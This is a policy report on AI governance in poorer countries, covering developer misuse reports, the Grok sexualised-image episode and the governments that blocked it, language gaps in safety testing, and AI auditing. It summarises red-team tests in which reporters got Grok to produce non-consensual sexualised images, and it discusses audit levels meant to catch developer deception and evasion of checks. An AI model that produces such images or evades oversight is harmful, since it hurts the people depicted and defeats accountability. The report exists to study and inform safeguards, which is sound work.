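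Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams and surveillance. In one case, a group whose methods matched those of Russian state espionage broke into a North African government technology authority and stole more than 300,000 national identity records, along with commercial data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities where appropriate, so a developer that monitors for misuse can alert a government that lacks the staff to detect an attack itself.

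Scams appear often in OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described ten cases, including a scam probably run from Cambodia that offered people paid tasks, and comment spam apparently from the Philippines. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on an organised crime network, apparently also in Cambodia, that used AI to make its scams more efficient. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that sounded less obviously foreign.

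Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new and says they are not typical, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them. The cases also involve people who set out to steal, spy or deceive, and none of the seven areas covers a lender or clinic that uses AI carelessly in its ordinary business.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender in a country without an AI regulator buys access to a foreign model from a local reseller. The model processes loan applications and mobile payment records and recommends whom to refuse. It wrongly classifies a market trader's irregular income as a sign that she will default, and the lender turns her down.

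OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all require a human to be involved in a lending decision. For a lender with 10,000 applications a month, spending five minutes on each takes about 830 hours, or five full-time reviewers. Alternatively, one clerk can approve the model's recommendations at one a minute. The AI developer receives the same text in both cases, and nothing in it looks like fraud or violence, so automatic detection is unlikely to flag it.

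| | What they are likely to know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | That the lender refused her, and perhaps that it used AI | Complain to the lender |
| Lender | The application, the recommendation and whether anyone checked it | Reconsider the loan |
| Reseller | Which lender is buying access, and how much it uses | Cut off the lender |
| Developer | The text sent to the model, and the reseller's account | Cut off the reseller or press it to drop the lender |

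Suppose a lender uses an Anthropic model, bought through a reseller, to assess a woman's loan application and then refuses it. Anthropic's policy requires the lender to tell her that it used AI but not to name the model or its developer, so she may not know whom to complain to. If she guesses correctly and complains to Anthropic, the company still has to find the lender among the reseller's customers. Even if it does, closing the account does not reverse the refusal, and the lender can switch to another model.

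She also has no contract with the developer. The liability section of DeepSeek's terms benefits some outsiders, but only the company's own affiliates, suppliers, licensors and employees. It requires a customer to cover DeepSeek's costs if somebody sues the company over that customer's breach. A court might still hold a developer responsible under general negligence or discrimination law, but she would have to identify the developer, pay for a lawyer and perhaps sue abroad.

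The policy could still help her if the lender takes it seriously. A bank that wants to keep its supplier, or that already trains its loan officers well, may introduce a proper review because the contract requires one. As with forest certificates, though, firms that were already careful are the most likely to comply.

### Weaker checks outside English

Developers cannot enforce a rule well in a language their systems handle badly. Abuse-detection software learns from labelled examples, and far more of these exist in English than in Yoruba or Bangla. Human investigators also need to know local slang and politics to tell a threat from a joke.

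In an exercise published by Singapore's media regulator in February 2025, testers from nine Asian countries drew more culturally biased answers from models in regional languages than in English. Singapore's AI safety institute led a larger exercise, published in January 2026, with government bodies and researchers from Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. They tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered five areas, such as privacy and violent crime, and the strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the kind of harm.

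The testers also compared automated grading with human judgement and found that the automated grader's reliability varied. Developers use such graders to check answers in bulk, so a developer whose grader misunderstands Kiswahili may not know that its safeguards are weaker in that language. Two open-weight models cannot represent every product, and a company that hosts its own model can add filters and monitoring that this exercise did not test.

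Users may struggle to read the rules if they are not published in a language they know well. Google offered the October 2025 version of its cloud policy in nine languages besides English, including Indonesian, French and Portuguese, but not in Arabic, Bangla, Hindi or Swahili. Meanwhile, scammers can use the models these rules cover to write convincing messages in languages they do not speak.

### Models with no account to close

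If a customer downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers, the developer does not see what they do with it and has no account to suspend. Meta asks people to report violations of its Llama 4 policy and could sue a user who breaks the licence, but it cannot disable their copy.

Meta's newer Muse Glimmer has fewer licence restrictions. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released the model in August under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not list forbidden uses. The full version runs on a single high-end graphics processor, and compressed versions run on less powerful hardware.

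The main safeguard left is the model's own behaviour. In results given by Hugging Face for a test of whether models handle personal information appropriately, Muse Glimmer had a violation rate of 26.4 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent for Google's Gemma 4 and 53.4 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3.6. A buyer's choice among these freely available models can therefore make a large difference. But users can retrain an open-weight model, so the developer's test results do not guarantee how a modified copy will behave.

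Open-weight models also have advantages for a country with few resources. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, local researchers can test the model or improve its command of a local language, and no foreign company can cut off access. But because the developer can no longer supervise the hospital's use of the model, someone else has to.

### When the customer is a government

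The Global Index on Responsible AI identifies credible evidence of harmful state AI in 35 countries, which suggests that governments can be among the worst offenders. Anthropic's policy forbids much of what those governments might want to do, including tracking people without their consent and selecting content to censor. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes officials and contractors using Anthropic's Claude models for such purposes anyway.

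In Mali, a single consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collected data from the country's mobile phone operators and compiled dossiers on people. In China, a religious affairs intelligence office used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that had previously needed many teams of analysts. Anthropic banned every account it linked to the surveillance operations it found. In June it also banned an account used to build a commercial system for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf, before the system was in operation.

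The Malian government then ran its platform locally on other models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that the company had seen others move to open-source models when its safeguards got in their way. A ban can still delay a government and deprive it of a better model, and it may stop a small contractor altogether. But it does not delete the dossiers or warn the people in them. Sharing intelligence with the authorities does not help those people either if the authorities ordered the surveillance.

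Companies also make exceptions for governments. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI requires customers to get its approval for national security, intelligence and police work, and considers who the customer is, what they want to do and how they will comply. It says that even approved customers may not use its tools for mass domestic surveillance. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, government agencies whose intended use of Llama is prohibited can write to the company with a detailed request. The company makes the decision in each case, and the people the agency may monitor have no say in it.

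Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a company could hold its own government to limits on the use of its AI. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that on 27 February the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. Anthropic had refused to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon made the designation under a law that lets it exclude suppliers from its purchasing on security grounds. The designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other federal contractors.

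The dispute shows that a company may keep a safeguard even when dropping it would be more profitable, at least in the short run. Here the state reversed the usual pressure by punishing the company for keeping its promise. Few host states could threaten a developer on that scale, so Anthropic risks much less by refusing Mali than by refusing Washington. But a restriction on mass domestic surveillance in an American contract covers people in the United States, so it does not protect a Malian whom an American agency watches from abroad.

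### Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Social media companies had global rules that failed locally long before AI developers did. Facebook banned hate speech in Myanmar as it did everywhere else, but Reuters found that in early 2015 only two people who spoke Burmese were reviewing posts for the company. Hate speech against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, spread on the platform. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A year later, United Nations investigators said Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate and had responded slowly and ineffectively. They blamed the army for the violence, and nobody can say how much of it better moderation would have prevented.

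After the criticism, Facebook commissioned an outside assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar and accepted that it had not done enough. It banned the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, in August 2018 and had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of that year. Facebook already had a rule against hate speech, but it increased the number of people who could apply it only after a catastrophe had drawn the attention of journalists and the United Nations.

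A company can also loosen its rules later. In January 2025, Meta, Facebook's parent company, rewrote its hate speech policy and allowed a much wider range of content. It also removed every mention of the "offline violence" that hate speech can cause, according to Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections*.

In Ethiopia, similar complaints arose during the war that began in Tigray in 2020. Facebook posts attacked Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and gave details of where he could be found. Gunmen shot him outside his home in November 2021. His son, Abrham Meareg, says he had reported the posts and that Facebook did not act in time. Meta says it invests heavily in moderation in Ethiopia and employs people who know the country's languages.

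Abrham Meareg sued Meta in December 2022. He filed in Kenya because moderators for the region had worked in Nairobi, and he is asking for a victims' fund, more moderators and an apology. In April 2025, nearly three and a half years after the killing, Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case. The borrower who was refused a loan would have a harder time finding a court, since a developer that sells through a reseller may have no staff or office in her region.

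## What happened when Grok's safeguards failed in Southeast Asia?

A government that cannot inspect an AI model may still be able to order internet providers to block it. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had no AI law in January 2026, but all three blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, within a week of one another because people were using it to digitally undress others in photographs.

Grok has a website, an app and an account on X, the social media platform that xAI owns. Users could reply to somebody's photo and ask the account to alter it, and the account posted the result in public. In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to Grok's website, and by December more and more people on X were asking for pictures of real women in bikinis. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that users could get these images with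 simple requests, without having to trick the model. xAI had already signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits developers to identifying risks from child sexual abuse material and from intimate images made without consent.

### Nine days of images

On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between then and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate is 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

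The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed about 65 per cent as sexualised, which implies just over 3 million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could make that estimate a fifth too high or too low. The group's definition also covered swimwear and included images whether or not the person had consented, so some of the 3 million may show people who, like Musk, wanted the picture.

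A third count supports the same conclusion. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a researcher who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day. At that rate, nine days would produce about 1.45 million.

On 6 January, X's head of product posted that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but did not mention the images. If the images drew some of that traffic, X would have lost visitors by stopping them, besides using engineers' time.

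### Three governments block Grok

Malaysia's communications regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), began by sending X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards, according to TechNode Global (2026). In its replies, X relied mainly on users to report bad images. MCMC considered this insufficient because the risk came from Grok's design.

X then limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users, on 8 January according to the New York Times and 9 January according to others. The number of images fell significantly. X argued that it could hold paying users responsible if they broke the law, but AI Forensics points out that the company was now charging for the capability instead of removing it.

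Ang (2026) reported in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* that Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. The Philippines announced its block on 15 January and imposed it the next day.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block began | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Law used | A 2020 ministerial regulation on private operators of electronic systems | The Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | A 2009 law on child pornography and a 2012 law on cybercrime |
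| Access returned | From 1 February, with conditions | 23 January | 21 January |
| Length of block | 22 days | 12 days | 5 days |

Officials blocked Grok under rules that were not written for chatbots. VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI* gives the legal basis for the Indonesian block, and The Manila Times' *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures* (2026) gives the legal basis for the Philippine one. In *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, Trajano (2026) argues that the three governments could act fast because they had blocked websites before, over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, and so had both the legal power and a routine for using it. Trajano rejects the explanation that they acted simply because their societies are religious, since other conservative countries faced the same images and did not block Grok.

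Malaysia also announced on 13 January that it would take X and xAI to court. MCMC maintained that the companies could be liable even though users had generated the content, according to The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026). xAI's terms of service, by contrast, make users responsible for what the model produces.

### Safeguards "where it's illegal"

X announced new restrictions late on 14 January, American time. Cyber Daily's *X claims fix of Grok nudity generation* (2026) reproduces the wording, which treats editing a photograph differently from generating a new image.

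| What a user might try | Restriction announced on 14 January | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a photo of a real person into revealing clothing, through the Grok account on X | Blocked, for paying users too | Everywhere |
| Create or edit any other image through the Grok account | Paying users only | Everywhere |
| Generate an image of a real person in a bikini, underwear or similar, through the account or the Grok feature inside X | Blocked | Only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" |
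| Do any of this on Grok's own website or app | None announced | |

The editing ban was fully voluntary, since it covered a woman in Ghana as well as one in Germany. The ban on generating images applied only in countries with a relevant law. Elsewhere, X offered no protection against a user who described a real person and asked for a picture of them in underwear. A safeguard of this kind cannot substitute for the state, because it takes effect only after the state has legislated.

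X also decided for itself which countries qualified. Profit's *xAI puts limits on Grok image editing after concerns from California, Europe* (2026) notes that xAI did not name the countries, so an official in a country with an old obscenity law could not tell whether X thought the law applied. Many laws also cover only nudity or sexual acts. The American Take It Down Act, for instance, may not cover a picture of someone in a bikini. New Zealand has courts and regulators, yet its law deals poorly with such images, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Sexualised deepfakes on X are a sign of things to come* (2026). In Britain, a rule against AI services that can create intimate images of adults without consent took effect only on 6 February, according to Andrews's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK nonconsensual explicit deepfake ban*.

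The geoblock also depended on the user's location, not the victim's. If Indonesia banned such images and a neighbouring country did not, a man in the neighbouring country could still generate a picture of an Indonesian woman and post it on X, where her colleagues in Jakarta could see it. Indonesian law would protect her only from users inside Indonesia, and less reliably from those who disguised their location with a virtual private network (VPN).

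It is unclear how the two bans worked together. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, called the announcement confusing because X had apparently blocked such images for everyone and then said it was blocking them in some places.

### Did the fixes hold?

On X itself, about half of the images that AI Forensics collected from the Grok account in the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10 per cent, and most of that fall came before X's announcement. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

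Elsewhere the fixes were patchy. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026) reports that the Associated Press found on the morning of 15 January that free users could still edit images with a button on X and on Grok's website and app. A user in California with a free account could still make pictures of people in bikinis. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with the separate chatbot and found mostly nudity and sexual activity, some of it involving people who might have been minors.

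Reuters ran the most systematic test, described in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexual or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person pictured had not consented.

| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
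| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

The decline between the two rounds could be due to chance. In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had also warned that the person was especially vulnerable. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so the safeguard was technically feasible.

All nine reporters were in rich countries with active regulators. Their results show that the fixes were incomplete there, but not what a user in Manila or Jakarta would have got, because xAI could have set stricter limits in the Philippines and Indonesia.

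### What the regulators checked

The Philippines was quickest to restore access. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) reports that, according to the country's cybercrime agency, xAI had contacted it and promised to disable image manipulation that could produce deepfakes and to exclude all pornography. The two sides had not yet held the formal meeting to settle the terms. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) mentions a technical assessment by several agencies and an official who said they had checked the safeguards and were satisfied. But the government based its conclusion that xAI had dealt with the immediate problem on information from xAI. The agencies were then to monitor how well the company kept its "self-policing" commitments.

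Six days after the Philippines lifted its block, Reuters' second round of tests showed that Grok would still manipulate photos for users in America and Britain. xAI had therefore broken its promise to Manila if that promise was worldwide, but may have kept it if it applied only in the Philippines.

In Malaysia, ministry officials and X's representatives discussed safeguards and legal compliance on 21 January, and MCMC restored access two days later. The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026) attributes the decision to X's own confirmation that it had put further measures in place. MCMC had shown some skepticism by rejecting X's written answers two weeks earlier, and it promised to keep monitoring.

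Indonesia took longest to lift its block on Grok and set the clearest conditions. X sent the communications minister a letter listing technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal enforcement and an incident response procedure. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that access was already back, but the ministry did not announce the conditional return until 1 February. According to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*, the ministry called the letter a basis for evaluation and said it would verify each measure and block Grok again if it found violations.

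The three governments therefore restored access on the basis of promises, before anyone had verified them. Any of the governments could have checked first with little effort. Reuters used nine people and 98 prompts for its test, and a ministry with few technical staff could run a similar one from local accounts before lifting a block, and again a month later.

### Did the threat of exclusion work?

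A block immediately increases what the company stands to lose by dropping a safeguard. Malaysia's experience supports this reading. The company answered two formal notices by referring to user reports, whereas a twelve-day block led to a meeting and further measures. None of the three countries needed an AI law, a specialist agency or a court ruling to get the company's attention.

However, other governments were pressing X at the same time, and some of them could do it more harm. French authorities had opened an investigation on 2 January, and India had demanded a review of Grok by 5 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January that could lead to large fines, and kept it open after X announced its changes (Ofcom, 2026). California's attorney general announced an investigation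 on 14 January, hours before X's statement. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

X introduced its paywall before any country had blocked Grok, so the blocks did not cause it, though fear of a block might have. The worldwide changes of 14 January came after two countries had blocked Grok, but also after Britain had opened an investigation and on the same day California opened one. The changes applied equally in India, which had threatened X but not blocked Grok. The most plausible effect of the blocks was the additional promises X made to individual governments, such as its pledge to the Philippines to end image manipulation. Those promises were broader than X's public statement, and there is little evidence of whether X kept them.

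In *What Indonesia and Malaysia's Grok ban teaches Small States*, Shareef thinks the speed of the blocks has lessons for smaller countries. Smaller countries could easily act as quickly, but X would lose much less if Sierra Leone shut it out than if Indonesia, the world's fourth most populous country, did. A small state acting alone would probably get whatever safeguards larger countries had already won.

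### The risks of blocking

A block also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Everyone in Indonesia who used Grok for homework or translation lost access for three weeks. Malaysia limited the damage by blocking Grok but not X, as its communications minister explained in a report by Bernama, the national news agency. But the pictures circulated on X, and people in other countries could still make more pictures of Malaysians. The block also did not compensate the women in the pictures.

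Users can also get around blocks. The Manila Times reported that users in Malaysia and Indonesia might still reach the version of Grok inside X through a VPN or by changing their network settings. Trajano warns that bans by single countries could push users towards less regulated tools. Blocking websites doesn't stop people from using open-weight image models they have already downloaded.

The more serious danger is that governments also block things people need to read. In June 2022 the National Telecommunications Commission, which carried out the Philippine block on Grok, ordered internet providers to block 26 websites, including the news sites Bulatlat and Pinoy Weekly, over alleged ties to "communist-terrorist groups". OONI's *iMAP State of Internet Censorship Report 2022* (2022), based on measurements from 23 Philippine internet providers, confirmed that 16 websites were blocked in the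 first half of that year.

Malaysia's power has a similar history. MCMC's notices to X cited Section 233 of the 1998 Act, which had also made it a crime to post offensive remarks online with the intention to annoy. In August 2025, five months before the Grok block, the Court of Appeal ruled that part unconstitutional in a case brought by Heidy Quah, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Court of Appeal Delivers Landmark Ruling on the Constitutionality of the Prohibition*.

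## Can AI audits and certificates stand in for inspection?

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok based on promises from X and xAI. A ministry with no testers of its own could ask a company for firmer evidence, such as an outside auditor's report or a certificate. Three quite different kinds of assessment are on sale, so how much the ministry would learn depends on what the examiner looked at.

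| Product | What the examiner looks at | What the reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Management certificate | An organisation's policies, responsibilities and records for AI | Whether the organisation has a system for managing AI |
| Audit of a deployed system | One system's training data, its results or its effects on people | How well that system works, and for whom |
| Assessment of a frontier developer | The most advanced models and, sometimes, the company's security and decision-making | Whether a model could cause severe harm and whether the company controls it as claimed |

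The main AI management certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how organisations manage AI. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) points out that the certificate covers governance processes and documents but not the behaviour of any deployed system. If the vendor of Publican AI, the customs software at Tema, held this certificate, importers would know that the vendor had procedures for handling errors. They would still need an audit of the software itself to learn whether its valuations matched what was in the containers.

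In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University propose that one outside examiner assess an AI system. The examiner would interview the people who build, use and are affected by the system, and also analyse its data and results. They tried this method on two systems, including a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They did not test whether organisations with better procedures build better systems, although the value of a management certificate depends on that assumption.

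### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of frontier developers, companies whose general-purpose AI is at most about a year behind the best. They want auditors to look at the whole company, because an accurate report on one product can still mislead. For example, a developer may control its public chatbot carefully while its own staff use a more powerful version without the same filters.

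The four AI Assurance Levels indicate how far readers can trust an auditor's conclusion. A high level does not mean the company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; they can query versions of one system and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
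| 2, moderate | Months; they see part of the model's workings, internal records and staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training of models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; they have full access to models and may examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
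| 4, very high | Continuous; several teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 audits for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at level 1 and could reach level 2 by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 after heavy investment.

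At level 1, auditors trust most of what the company tells them. TÜV Rheinland was in a similar position when the breast implant maker PIP hid its industrial silicone before each visit. A level 2 audit could also miss such careful concealment.

Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier auditors paid by the companies they examine could become as unreliable as the auditors in Gujarat. Philanthropists and the AI companies themselves fund most assessments today. Philanthropic money removes only part of the pressure on evaluators, who still need a developer's permission to test its next model. Developers also negotiate scope, access and publication rights in confidential contracts, and rarely give evaluators more than a few weeks.

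Money for audits could come instead from insurers, a levy on the industry, businesses that rely on the models, or a pool run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on which works best, but they insist that someone other than the audited company fund level 3 audits. Developers could therefore keep paying for audits at levels 1 and 2, the only ones likely in the near future. Some of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research or for an AI insurance company, all of which would gain from a bigger market for audits.

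A host state may learn little of what it needs to know from even a good frontier assessment. In the paper's example of a level 1 conclusion, auditors found no evidence, over three weeks, that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A hospital in Accra would still not know from this whether the model understands a patient who writes in Twi.

### Fewer than 20 in ten years

Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems over ten years in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Britain, by contrast, had 524 firms selling AI assurance goods or services in 2024.

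Eticas, which Galdon Clavell founded, sells audits, and its non-profit arm published the count, so the source has an interest in showing that the world needs more audits. The count is also rough. It seems to list a series of assessments as one entry, since a university laboratory in Chile has published summaries of more than a dozen on its own. It leaves out audits that clients kept secret, including at least two by Eticas. Nobody knows how many of the 234 algorithms are still in use. But even if the true number of audits were several times higher, most of these systems would never have had one.

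Dias wrote *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, campaigners and academics. The report draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, who described shortages of money, computing power and skills. A large American comparison of 30 language models required $38,001 in access fees for the closed models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. Renting suitable processors from Google costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month. Auditors also need to know statistics, the law and the society in which people use the system, and many who acquire those skills emigrate for better pay.

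One interviewee told Dias that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to offer ISO/IEC 42001 management certificates. Another had noticed that the companies buying assurance in these countries were mainly those that had foreign clients and needed it because of rules such as the EU's AI Act. A lender with only local borrowers does not have that reason to buy it.

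Tests designed elsewhere can also miss the most common local form of discrimination. A widely used set of questions for detecting bias in language models covers race, religion, disability and several other categories, but not caste. To adapt it for India, evaluators had to rewrite the questions, have people check that they made sense there, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and develop new measures. An auditor who used the original version could honestly report that a model had passed without testing it for caste bias.

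Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the root of the problem is a lack of funding, not a lack of capacity, because auditors appear once somebody pays for audits. They describe their own engagements as small and cheap. They are probably right about cost when an auditor examines a single scoring system. Comparing 30 language models takes a great deal of computing, but checking one system's past predictions against what happened takes little. Access to the records is the scarcer resource for that kind of audit.

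### A child-welfare model, per 100,000 children

One of the unpublished audits shows what an auditor can learn with access. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a model that a Latin American government used to identify children at risk. Eticas cannot name the country because of confidentiality rules. The model combined 280 variables from sources such as the census, schools and criminal records, and the dataset covered 3.9 million children. Every month, local childhood offices in the pilot areas used the model to draw up lists of children to prioritise. It suggested an alert for the 5 per cent with the highest scores.

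The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, which happened to about 3 in every 1,000 children. Its headline score was 0.94 out of 1. At its alert threshold, it detected 73 per cent of the children who were separated. These figures give the following result for 100,000 children.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child was separated | 219 | 81 | 300 |
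| Child was not separated | 4,781 | 94,919 | 99,700 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,000 alerts, 219 (about 4 per cent) were correct. The model missed 81 of the 300 children it was meant to find.

The score of 0.94 is compatible with this because it measures how well the model ranks children. If one separated child and one other child are picked at random, the model gives the separated child the higher score 94 per cent of the time. The rarity of separation affects the share of correct alerts but not this figure. If separation were ten times as common and the model ranked children just as well, about a third of alerts at the same threshold would be correct, and the score would still be 0.94.

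The model did almost 15 times better than chance, since choosing 5,000 children at random would find about 15 of the 300. A high share of wrong alerts may be acceptable if an alert only leads a social worker to offer help, but it is much worse if the alert puts a family under suspicion. In either case, a caseworker who takes 0.94 to mean "94 per cent accurate" will trust the alerts too much and may neglect a child the model has missed.

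The table also treats separation as the test of whether a child was at risk, and that is doubtful. The developers tried five possible outcomes and chose separation because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious abuse without being separated, sometimes because the authorities never learn of them. The table counts these children as "not separated", so some of the 4,781 alerts that look wrong may have identified children who needed help, and the 81 misses leave out those the model failed to flag.

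Eticas found further problems in the data. The developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information on their parents, when they trained and tested the model, but the model scored them anyway. Children who were citizens received high-risk predictions 1.62 times as often as foreign children, probably because many migrant children had no national identification number and so were largely missing from the records. Indigenous children were still flagged more often even though the model did not use indigenous status as a variable, and leaving it out made the difference harder to monitor.

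A management certificate would probably not reveal any of this. A certifier might ask for the ministry's AI policy, its risk assessment, the name of the responsible official and its record of the model's performance. The ministry could produce all four, and the record could accurately state 0.94. A careful certifier might ask why the ministry chose that measure, and a ministry with good procedures might be more likely to order a proper test. But certification does not require the certifier to compare the alerts with what happened to the children, just as the social auditors at Rana Plaza did not have to test the columns.

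Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cannot say whether anyone carried out the recommendations, and they assume the model is still running.

### Who lets the auditor in, and who reads the report

Eticas also audited Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient's condition may be deteriorating. By 2021 the system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 hospitals and clinics. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit and published it in full that year.

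The auditors worked from 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital. Robot Laura predicted about twice as many deaths as occurred, which its developers intended because a false alarm does less harm than a missed patient. But its errors were uneven among patients aged 18 to 39. In this group, 68 per cent of alerts for men were correct, against 39 per cent for women, and the system also missed too many women who were in danger. The auditors recommended warning hospital staff about this and adjusting the threshold. A doctor at another hospital can read those findings and watch younger women more closely, but a caseworker using the child-welfare model cannot read the audit of that model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report whether Robot Laura's errors later became less uneven.

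GIZ, the German development agency, paid Eticas to carry out lighter checks on 13 AI systems in Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific between 2022 and 2026. The systems included a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda and a landslide warning system in Rwanda. The developers gave Eticas access to their code, data and models, and Eticas found significant risks in every system. Most projects were still at an early stage, so changes were easy to make. For the coffee tool, Eticas recommended including more balanced data on men and women and removing farmers' identities before releasing any data.

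Eticas found that a platform giving farming advice in Kenya and India had checked its answers carefully but had no structured defence against users who try to manipulate the model with hidden instructions. It also asked who would be responsible if the advice harmed a farmer, since several organisations supplied the data, models and services.

These 13 assessments show that outsiders can examine AI systems in poor countries at modest cost if the developers cooperate. These developers had a reason to cooperate, since the agency supporting their projects had arranged the assessments. But they received no certificate, contract or extra funding for fixing the problems found, and faced no penalty for ignoring the advice.

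Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a government system in the Indian state of Telangana. The system links records that appear to belong to the same person and can affect whether people receive welfare. Amnesty could not get access to it, so in 2024 it published its audit method and its findings on human rights instead. Even a large, well-known organisation with the money and skills for an audit can't complete one if the body running the system refuses to cooperate.

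### New York requires audits

A law can make audits compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that employers use to select job applicants or staff for promotion. An independent auditor must check the software every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

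The auditor calculates impact ratios. If a tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's ratio is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem worth investigating. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

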